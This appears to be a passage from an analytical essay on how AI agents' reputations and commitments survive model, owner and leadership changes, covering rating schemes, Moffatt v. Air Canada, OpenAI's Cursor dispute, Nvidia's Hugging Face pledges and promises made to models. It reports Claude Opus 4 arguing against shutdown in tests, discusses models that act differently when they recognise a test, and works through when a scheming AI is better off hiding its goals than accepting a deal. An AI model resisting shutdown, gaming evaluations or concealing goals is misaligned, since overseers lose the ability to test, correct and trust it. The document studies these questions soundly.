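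Kalu and colleagues propose keeping a separate reputation for each version and, where possible, for the operator. Their system would also consider whether an agent is active, out of date or withdrawn. Signed statements about a model's origin could help identify the version, as could fingerprinting, in which an outsider uses a model's answers to work out which one it is.

Even a careful registry depends on account holders keeping control of their accounts. In July 2018, attackers obtained the login of a maintainer of ESLint, a widely used tool for checking JavaScript code, and published malicious software under that maintainer's trusted name. Kalu and colleagues treat such cases as outside what reputation systems can handle, because these systems depend on the identity being genuine.

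When nobody reports a change of model, a rating can protect customers by giving older evidence less weight. *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs* (Chiu, Zhang and van der Schaar, 2026) uses such a rating in a simulated market where AI agents bid for work. In one set of runs, each job counted 85% as much as the next one. A newcomer starts with the market's average rating, which counts as one additional job.

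Suppose the average is 0.5 and an agent has a very long record of perfect work, which earns it a rating of 0.93. Its operator then switches to a model that scores 0.6 on a typical job. After ten jobs with the new model, the rating has dropped to 0.66. If the agent had done 1,000 perfect jobs before the switch, a simple average of all its scores would still be above 0.99.

The rating ignores useful evidence when the model has not changed, since 1,000 perfect jobs count for no more than about seven recent ones. If an operator could register again for free, the average starting rating would also reward a bad agent for changing its name, as Friedman and Resnick's argument implies. A version number on each rating would preserve some of this evidence, because customers could discount the old record only when the model had changed.

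### Whether a new model faces a turnover trap

Something like the turnover trap, in which a rival tests a newcomer and the newcomer may bluff, could happen in business. Suppose the shipping company in the port town uses an AI agent to negotiate harbour fees and then replaces the agent's model. The town's officials might make a harsh demand to see how the new model responds. The company, expecting this, might instruct the agent to refuse the first few demands, whatever they are.

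A model has no term of office to protect, so any reason to bluff would have to come from its operator's instructions or its training. The evidence for the trap concerns disputes between states, so it applies to models only by analogy.

Testing could make the trap much weaker for models than for leaders. Nobody can rehearse a crisis with a new president, but the developer can run a new model through thousands of invented disputes before release. If the model is on public sale, the town's officials can buy access and practise against it. To show how much this might matter, the table returns to the two-island example, in which the rival begins with a 30% belief that the leader is resolute, and adds a test that the rival can run before making any demand.

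| Test | Belief after a resolute result | Belief after an irresolute result | Expected number of wars |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | n/a | n/a | 0.65 |
| Right nine times in ten | 79% | 5% | 0.065 |
| The same, but an irresolute model recognises the test half the time and acts resolute | 41% | 9% | 0.65 |

A good test reduces the expected number of wars to a tenth. The rival leaves both islands alone if the test shows that the leader is resolute, and otherwise makes demands that the leader will almost certainly accept.

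If an irresolute model recognises the test half the time, the test does not reduce the expected number of wars in this example. A resolute result is then too weak to make the rival hold back. When the rival's belief that the model is resolute is below 44%, the expected number of wars rises in proportion to that belief, so the increase after a resolute result exactly cancels the decrease after an irresolute one. A model that behaves differently when it recognises a test can therefore undo the advantage that models have over leaders.

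Zhang and colleagues expect uncertainty about an agent to have a large effect when the agent is new and the public has little experience of it, because benchmark scores can be only loosely related to performance on the job. They also note that much of an agent's work is invisible to its clients.

Wu and colleagues found that current models' response to pressure depends on the kind of pressure. The five leading models passed at least 93% of the tests in which a teammate pushed for something unsafe, but they often gave in when bargaining. When a scripted teammate demanded a worse split of some supplies, appealed to guilt and threatened to leave, the leading models accepted its offer in 81% of runs. With an ordinary teammate, they accepted a weaker offer in only 6%.

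Claude Opus 5.5 gave in to the pushy teammate in 90% of runs at its default reasoning effort, rising to 96% at high effort.

A negotiator who knew these results would expect a new model to give way. This low initial belief in its resolve weakens the trap, because the demands meet little resistance. The expectation could be wrong, since in the tests the teammate was on the model's own side, the goal was the best joint result, and the accepted deals still averaged 95% of the best joint total. An operator can also write tougher instructions, although the files in Kang and colleagues' experiment changed one model's conduct and barely affected the others.

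Copies of a model share one disposition, so evidence about one copy is evidence about the rest. If 500 suppliers deal with copies of the same purchasing agent and share what they learn, their uncertainty about it may last days, whereas foreign governments can remain unsure of a new leader for years. But a supplier who finds that the agent always gives in after a third refusal can tell the other 499, and all of them can exploit this at once. The operator's best response may be to replace the model, which makes the suppliers uncertain again.

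The share of time partners spend uncertain depends on how quickly they learn about a new model or leader and how often a new one takes over. If they need two weeks to learn how a new model behaves and the operator replaces it twice a year, they are uncertain about 8% of the time. If they need a year to learn about a president who serves for four, they are uncertain 25% of the time.

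## What happens to AI commitments when owners and developers change

A new model may behave differently from the old one, but promises the old one made in a company's name do not disappear when it is replaced. Customers can sue over what a company's agent told them. Developers also make pledges to the public, which hardly anyone can enforce, and some have recently made promises to their own models, which cannot sue.

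### Promises an agent makes for its deployer

In November 2022 Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, and Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto. According to the airline's chatbot, customers could claim its reduced bereavement fare up to 90 days after the ticket was issued. The policy on another page of the site did not allow claims after travel, and Air Canada refused the refund. In February 2023 an employee admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words" and said the airline had noted the problem so it could update the chatbot.

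Moffatt took the claim to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims. Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. In the tribunal's decision, *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, Rivers (2024) wrote that this argument in effect treated the chatbot as a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. He called it remarkable, held that the chatbot was just part of the airline's website, and ordered Air Canada to pay 812 Canadian dollars.

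The airline was liable for negligent misrepresentation, a civil wrong with five elements: the company owed the customer a duty of care, its statement was misleading, it was careless in making the statement, the customer reasonably relied on it, and the customer lost money as a result. All five concern what happened around the time of the conversation, so replacing the chatbot the next morning would not have changed what the airline owed. Rivers had no need to discuss replacement, because he reasoned that the airline itself had made the statement, and the airline still existed.

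The decision is weak authority. Hedley (2024), in a post to a law mailing list titled *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, called it a low-level ruling that analysed the problem only superficially. Air Canada also made its opponent's case easier by relying on contract terms that it never produced. But the lawyer Barry Sookman (2024), in a commentary also titled *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, describes the ruling as an incremental development of older law on pre-programmed automated tools.

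Statutes also allow people to be held responsible for what AI systems do. Under the US E-SIGN Act of 2000, a contract is not invalid just because an electronic agent helped make it, as long as the agent's action is legally attributable to the person it would bind. A California law, AB 316, in force since January 2026, bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. They can still argue that the harm was unforeseeable or that something else caused it.

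Taft similarly held that a state, in this case Costa Rica, remains bound by its previous government's promises. There are limits in both cases. Taft refused to enforce a concession that Tinoco's officials had no power to grant, and a customer who gets a chatbot to agree to sell a car for a dollar will struggle to show that relying on the offer was reasonable.

A binding promise can still be broken. Suppose a wholesaler's AI purchasing agent promises a supplier an extra 2% for early delivery, and its operator then installs a new model without passing on the old one's messages. The new model refuses to pay. The wholesaler still owes the money, but the supplier has to prove the promise was made, as Moffatt did with a screenshot. The extra on $100,000 of goods is $2,000, which may not be worth a lawsuit.

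Selling the deploying company complicates matters, because the answer depends on what the buyer buys. These are the usual rules in common-law countries.

| Change | Who owes what the agent promised |
|---|---|
| The company replaces the model | The same company |
| A buyer acquires the company's shares | The same company, under a new owner |
| The company merges into another | The company that survives the merger |
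| A buyer takes the agent and the customer list but not the company | Usually the seller, unless the buyer agreed to take the promise over |

A share sale is like a change of government, because the company keeps its obligations under new owners. An asset sale is more like the break-up of an empire, because the debts have to be divided. An asset sale is riskier for customers, since the buyer does not usually take on the seller's obligations, and the seller may have no assets left by the time customers complain. Courts make exceptions, for example where the buyer is really the old company under another name, but a customer may have to sue to benefit from them.

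Business partners often protect themselves against a share sale with a *change-of-control clause*, which lets them leave the contract if the other company gets a new owner. OpenAI used such a clause in 2026.

### OpenAI and the new owner of Cursor

Cursor is a tool for writing software with AI models from several developers. SpaceX, the rocket company controlled by Elon Musk, completed its $60 billion purchase of Cursor's parent company on 14 August 2026. Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (2026) announced that OpenAI would end its contract with Cursor on 12 November, giving the longest notice the contract allowed. Until then, Cursor would get no new OpenAI models, including the forthcoming Astra.

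OpenAI's complaint was about Musk, not Cursor, whose team it had worked with for nearly four years and praised warmly. It wrote that Twitter had broken its contract with OpenAI after Musk bought it, and that Musk had admitted under oath that his AI company, xAI, had violated OpenAI's terms of service. Twitter and xAI are now part of SpaceX. Thibault Sottiaux, an OpenAI executive, described the decision to end Cursor's access to OpenAI's models as a matter of trust, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI to End Cursor Access to Its AI Models*.

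The persistence formula needs a small change here. It assumes that observers know nothing about the successor except the pool it comes from, but OpenAI knew exactly who the new owner was. The fresh draw then becomes a belief about that owner:

belief after the sale = λ × belief about the old company + (1 − λ) × belief about the new owner

Suppose OpenAI had been 95% sure that Cursor would respect its terms, and that λ is 0.3 because the new owner will make most of the decisions that matter. If OpenAI thinks there is a 40% chance that Musk's companies will respect the terms, its confidence falls to 57%. If it thought another buyer had an 80% chance of respecting them, its confidence would fall only to 85%.

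OpenAI may have had other motives. The market research firm IDC reads the withdrawal as a competitive move in *OpenAI’s Cursor Withdrawal Heats Up the Battle for Agentic Coding* (2026), since OpenAI sells its own coding tool, Codex. OpenAI was also feuding with Musk, a co-founder who had sued the company and lost in May. He answered the announcement by calling its leaders untrustworthy. Cursor's chief executive, Michael Truell, said he had trusted OpenAI to be neutral infrastructure and that its models served about 5% of his users' traffic.

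OpenAI was ending its custom contract, but developers could have gone on using its models in Cursor through their own OpenAI accounts, at standard prices. This fits distrust of SpaceX better than a wish to damage Cursor. It isn't conclusive, though, because developers who had to arrange and pay for their own access would also have had a reason to try Codex.

The cutoff never happened. OpenAI extended access when the deadline arrived, and on 2 December the two companies announced a new agreement with stronger protections governing the use of OpenAI's models and their outputs. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX’s Grok Build* that the tool, by then renamed Grok Build, kept OpenAI's models and gained Astra.

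Musk still controlled SpaceX in December, so a change of owner is very unlikely to explain OpenAI's reversal. OpenAI did not say that it had come to trust him. Clubic's *OpenAI fait volte-face* notes that OpenAI did not explain its decision and that outsiders do not know what the new protections are. The article relays guesses that TechCrunch labelled as such, including that OpenAI may have wanted more revenue before selling shares to the public and that SpaceX may have wanted to keep popular models in a product it had just paid $60 billion for.

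On the charitable reading, OpenAI replaced trust with stricter terms. The change-of-control clause helped because it let OpenAI threaten to leave when it doubted the new owner. A government that doubts a neighbour's new president can usually withdraw from a treaty too, but treaties seldom provide for a change of leader or set a deadline for deciding whether to stay.

### Nvidia's promises about Hugging Face

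Hugging Face is a website where developers share AI models and datasets. More than 18 million people use it, on many makes of chip. In 2023 Nvidia, the largest maker of AI chips, invested in it alongside its competitors Intel, AMD and Qualcomm. According to Observer's *Why Clément Delangue Sold Hugging Face to Nvidia After Turning It Down* (2026), Hugging Face later refused $500 million from Nvidia because its chief executive, Clément Delangue, did not want a single dominant investor. On 3 September 2026 Nvidia announced that it would buy Hugging Face for $12.9 billion.

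Delangue's stated reason was that open-source AI had reached a turning point and needed more resources and scale. The main worry, Lilly (2026) explains in *It's Official*, was that Nvidia would favour its own chips and software on the site. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, tried to settle this on the day of the announcement. In *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face*, Huang (2026) promised that the site would stay open to every model builder, keep supporting other companies' chips, and not require anyone to use Nvidia's.

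Ten weeks later, on 11 November, Huang resigned before the sale had closed, and Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, became interim chief executive. Hindustan Times' *Nvidia names CFO Colette Kress interim CEO after Jensen Huang's resignation* reports that the board's new chair, Harvey Jones, said he expected customer commitments to continue without interruption. Delangue wrote that he would keep fighting for open-source AI. According to Mint's *What would Jensen Huang’s Nvidia exit mean for open-source AI?* (2026), developers and industry watchers still wondered whether the new leader would follow the same strategy.

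Developers' doubt makes sense if the policy was Huang's own. He had campaigned publicly for open models, and his first post on X, in July, shared an open letter on the subject. But Nvidia had also released more than 500 models on Hugging Face, and the staff who built them did not resign with him. Developers who credited the promise to Huang had more reason to worry than those who credited it to the company.

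It also matters where Huang made each promise. Inside the Suits' *NVIDIA buys Hugging Face* (2026), a page on a website that tracks executives' public promises, lists three from the notice Nvidia filed with the US securities regulator: Hugging Face will stay open, users will upload and download what they like, and other chipmakers will keep their support. The page attributes the promise not to require Nvidia's chips only to Huang's personal account. But Huang also made that promise as chief executive on Nvidia's own blog, so it is hard to treat as a private opinion.

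Neither a blog post nor a filing gives developers much to enforce. American law punishes companies for misleading investors, so Nvidia's filing had to be honest at the time, but a later board can generally change the plan. Developers would also find it hard to claim a contract, because they gave nothing in return for the promise.

Nvidia has less incentive to keep the site open than it seems. It would damage what it paid for if developers left, but its other business is far larger. Hindustan Times values Nvidia at $4 trillion, and the price of Hugging Face is about a third of 1% of that. If steering developers towards its own chips raised Nvidia's value by half of 1%, it would gain more than it lost even if Hugging Face became worthless.

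A competition authority could turn the promises into obligations by making them conditions of approving the deal. Those conditions would bind the company whoever runs it. Mint cites a Reuters report that the US Department of Justice had opened an investigation into the deal. Regulators sometimes approve purchases on conditions. In 2023 the European Commission let Microsoft buy the games publisher Activision Blizzard after Microsoft committed to letting players stream Activision's games on rival services for ten years, with an independent trustee monitoring compliance.

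Nvidia expects to close the deal in the first half of 2027, so in December 2026 there was not yet a promise to keep or break. Inside the Suits sensibly suggests checking, a year after closing, whether developers can still upload, download and run a model built for AMD or Intel chips on equal terms.

### A pledge dropped without a change of leader

A developer can abandon a promise without changing leaders. In 2023 Anthropic, an AI developer led by Dario Amodei, published its Responsible Scaling Policy, which tied the training and release of more capable models to safety measures. The company promised to pause if its models' abilities outran its ability to make them safe. Version 3.0 of the policy, which took effect in February 2026 while Amodei still led the company, dropped that pledge. Under the new version, Anthropic would no longer hold back on its own if it lacked a significant lead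 over its competitors.

Anthropic argued that a pause by one careful developer could make the world less safe, because the developers with the weakest protections would then set the pace. It added that governments had done less than it had hoped when it wrote the first version of the policy, and that no company could meet some of the strictest safeguards alone. The new policy separates what Anthropic will do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and requires regular public reports on risk.

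Chris Painter of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, told *Time* magazine that he saw the logic but worried that without clear thresholds, danger could build up gradually, with no single moment that sets off an alarm. A more basic objection is that the pledge mattered only in a race, because a company with no close competitors gives up little by pausing. A promise that lapses when rivals are close therefore lapses when keeping it would require a sacrifice.

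Anthropic kept the pledge in 2023 and 2024, but observers could learn little from this because dangerous models seemed some way off and the pledge was easy to keep. Tomz's lenders similarly learned little from payments in good years.

In Anthropic's favour, the policy had always allowed the company's board to make changes, and the company announced this one openly and gave reasons. A company that does this is more trustworthy than one that simply stops keeping its pledge. But the people who relied on the pledge, such as employees who had joined because of it, had no say in the change.

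When a company abandons a promise just after a takeover, observers can blame the new owner and keep some faith in the old staff. In Anthropic's case, there was no new owner to blame. Either its leaders had been less committed than they seemed, or they had meant the pledge and circumstances changed. Both explanations are reasons not to rely on a voluntary pledge by any developer in the same position, whether or not its management has changed.

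### Promises to the models themselves

In November 2025 Anthropic promised to keep the weights (the trained parameters) of all the models it had publicly released, even after retiring them, for at least as long as the company exists. It also promised to interview each model before retirement and record any preferences it has about future models, but did not promise to act on those preferences.

Anthropic gave several reasons for preserving retired models. Some users are attached to particular models, researchers can learn from old ones, and models might have interests that matter morally. Anthropic also cited safety. In fictional test scenarios, Claude Opus 4 had argued against being shut down, especially when its replacement would not share its values, and it sometimes misbehaved when testers left it no acceptable way to object. Anthropic hoped that models would have less reason to resist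 retirement if it was not final.

In these tests the model was like a departing leader who cares who comes next. A promise to preserve its weights does not directly address that concern, because the successor will still take over the work. The promise also costs little, since storing the files takes up hardly any of a large company's budget. Keeping an old model running for the public is expensive, and Anthropic did not promise that.

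*Making deals with early schemers* (2025), by Julian Stastny, Olli Järviniemi and Buck Shlegeris, proposes larger bargains with an AI system that secretly has goals its developers did not intend but is too weak to pursue them successfully. People could promise to give it resources later for its own ends if it admits its goals or does honest work now. The system might accept because its developer will soon replace it, perhaps with one that has different goals, so its position will not improve.

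Turnover among owners and developers can make an AI system better off refusing a deal. Suppose the system values getting its way at 100 and has a 2% chance of managing it by hiding, which gives hiding an expected value of 2. An offer worth 10 is better than hiding only if the chance of payment is above 20%. If payment is due in the distant future and each successive management has a 60% chance of honouring the promise, the chance of payment is 22% after three managements and 13% after four. A fourth management therefore makes the offer worse than hiding, even though the people who made it were sincere.

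In *Notes on cooperating with unaligned AIs* and *Being honest with AIs*, both from 2025, Lukas Finnveden argues that honesty is a foundation for deals with AI systems. Developers routinely put models in invented situations to see what they do, so a model has good reason to suspect that a generous offer is another test. He proposes that companies adopt a policy of honesty towards AI systems, at least in some settings that models can recognise. New managers would have to keep to the policy too, because one later deception would give models grounds to doubt every earlier assurance.

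Some people object to paying AI models at all. A model's stated preferences may only echo its training, and money paid to a system with no interests would be wasted. Payment might also look like a reward for having the wrong goals. Defenders can answer that the sums are small next to the damage hidden goals might do, and that someone who doubts that models have interests can still want them to have a reason to be candid.

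### Making a promise to a model last

A model cannot own property or go to court, so a contract with one has little legal force. A developer could instead sign a contract with a human organisation that agrees to act on the model's behalf and can sue if the developer fails to pay. Like the developer's other contracts, this one would still bind the developer after a share sale. The organisation would need to make sure that no clause releases a new owner from the contract, and that anyone who buys only the weights must also take on the promise.

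Anthropic's promise to keep model weights for the lifetime of the company covers a share sale but not the company's failure. In a bankruptcy, the weights would probably be its most valuable property, and whoever bought them would not have made any promises to the models.

Moving the assets out of the company closes part of the gap. In the example, a developer could put the payment in a *trust*, where one person holds property for another's benefit. Later managers could not spend the money. If that raised the chance of payment to 80%, the offer would be worth 8 to the system instead of about 1.

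Trusts normally need a beneficiary who can go to court, but American states make an exception for pets. A dog's owner can leave money for its care, and the owner or a court can appoint someone to enforce the trust. Lawmakers could extend this exception to AI models. A trustee could also hold copies of the weights, but each extra copy of a powerful model is another that someone could steal, which gives developers a serious reason to refuse.

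The law professor Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein go further in *AI Rights for Human Safety* and propose giving AI systems the right to make contracts, hold property and sue. A statute granting these rights would bind every developer, whoever ran it, but a later legislature could repeal it. Costa Rica's congress cancelled Tinoco's contracts with a single law. Britain then took up the case of the bank and the oil company, but models have no foreign government to do that for them.

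A developer can publish what it promised, to which model, and whether it paid, without any new law. A new manager then cannot claim ignorance of the debt, and employees and journalists can complain if the company defaults. The record could also reach later models, because developers train them on published text. A model offered a deal could then judge the company by how it treated earlier creditors, as lenders judge a government. It would also find accounts of how Anthropic revised its pause pledge, and it might reasonably ask for the money to be held in trust.
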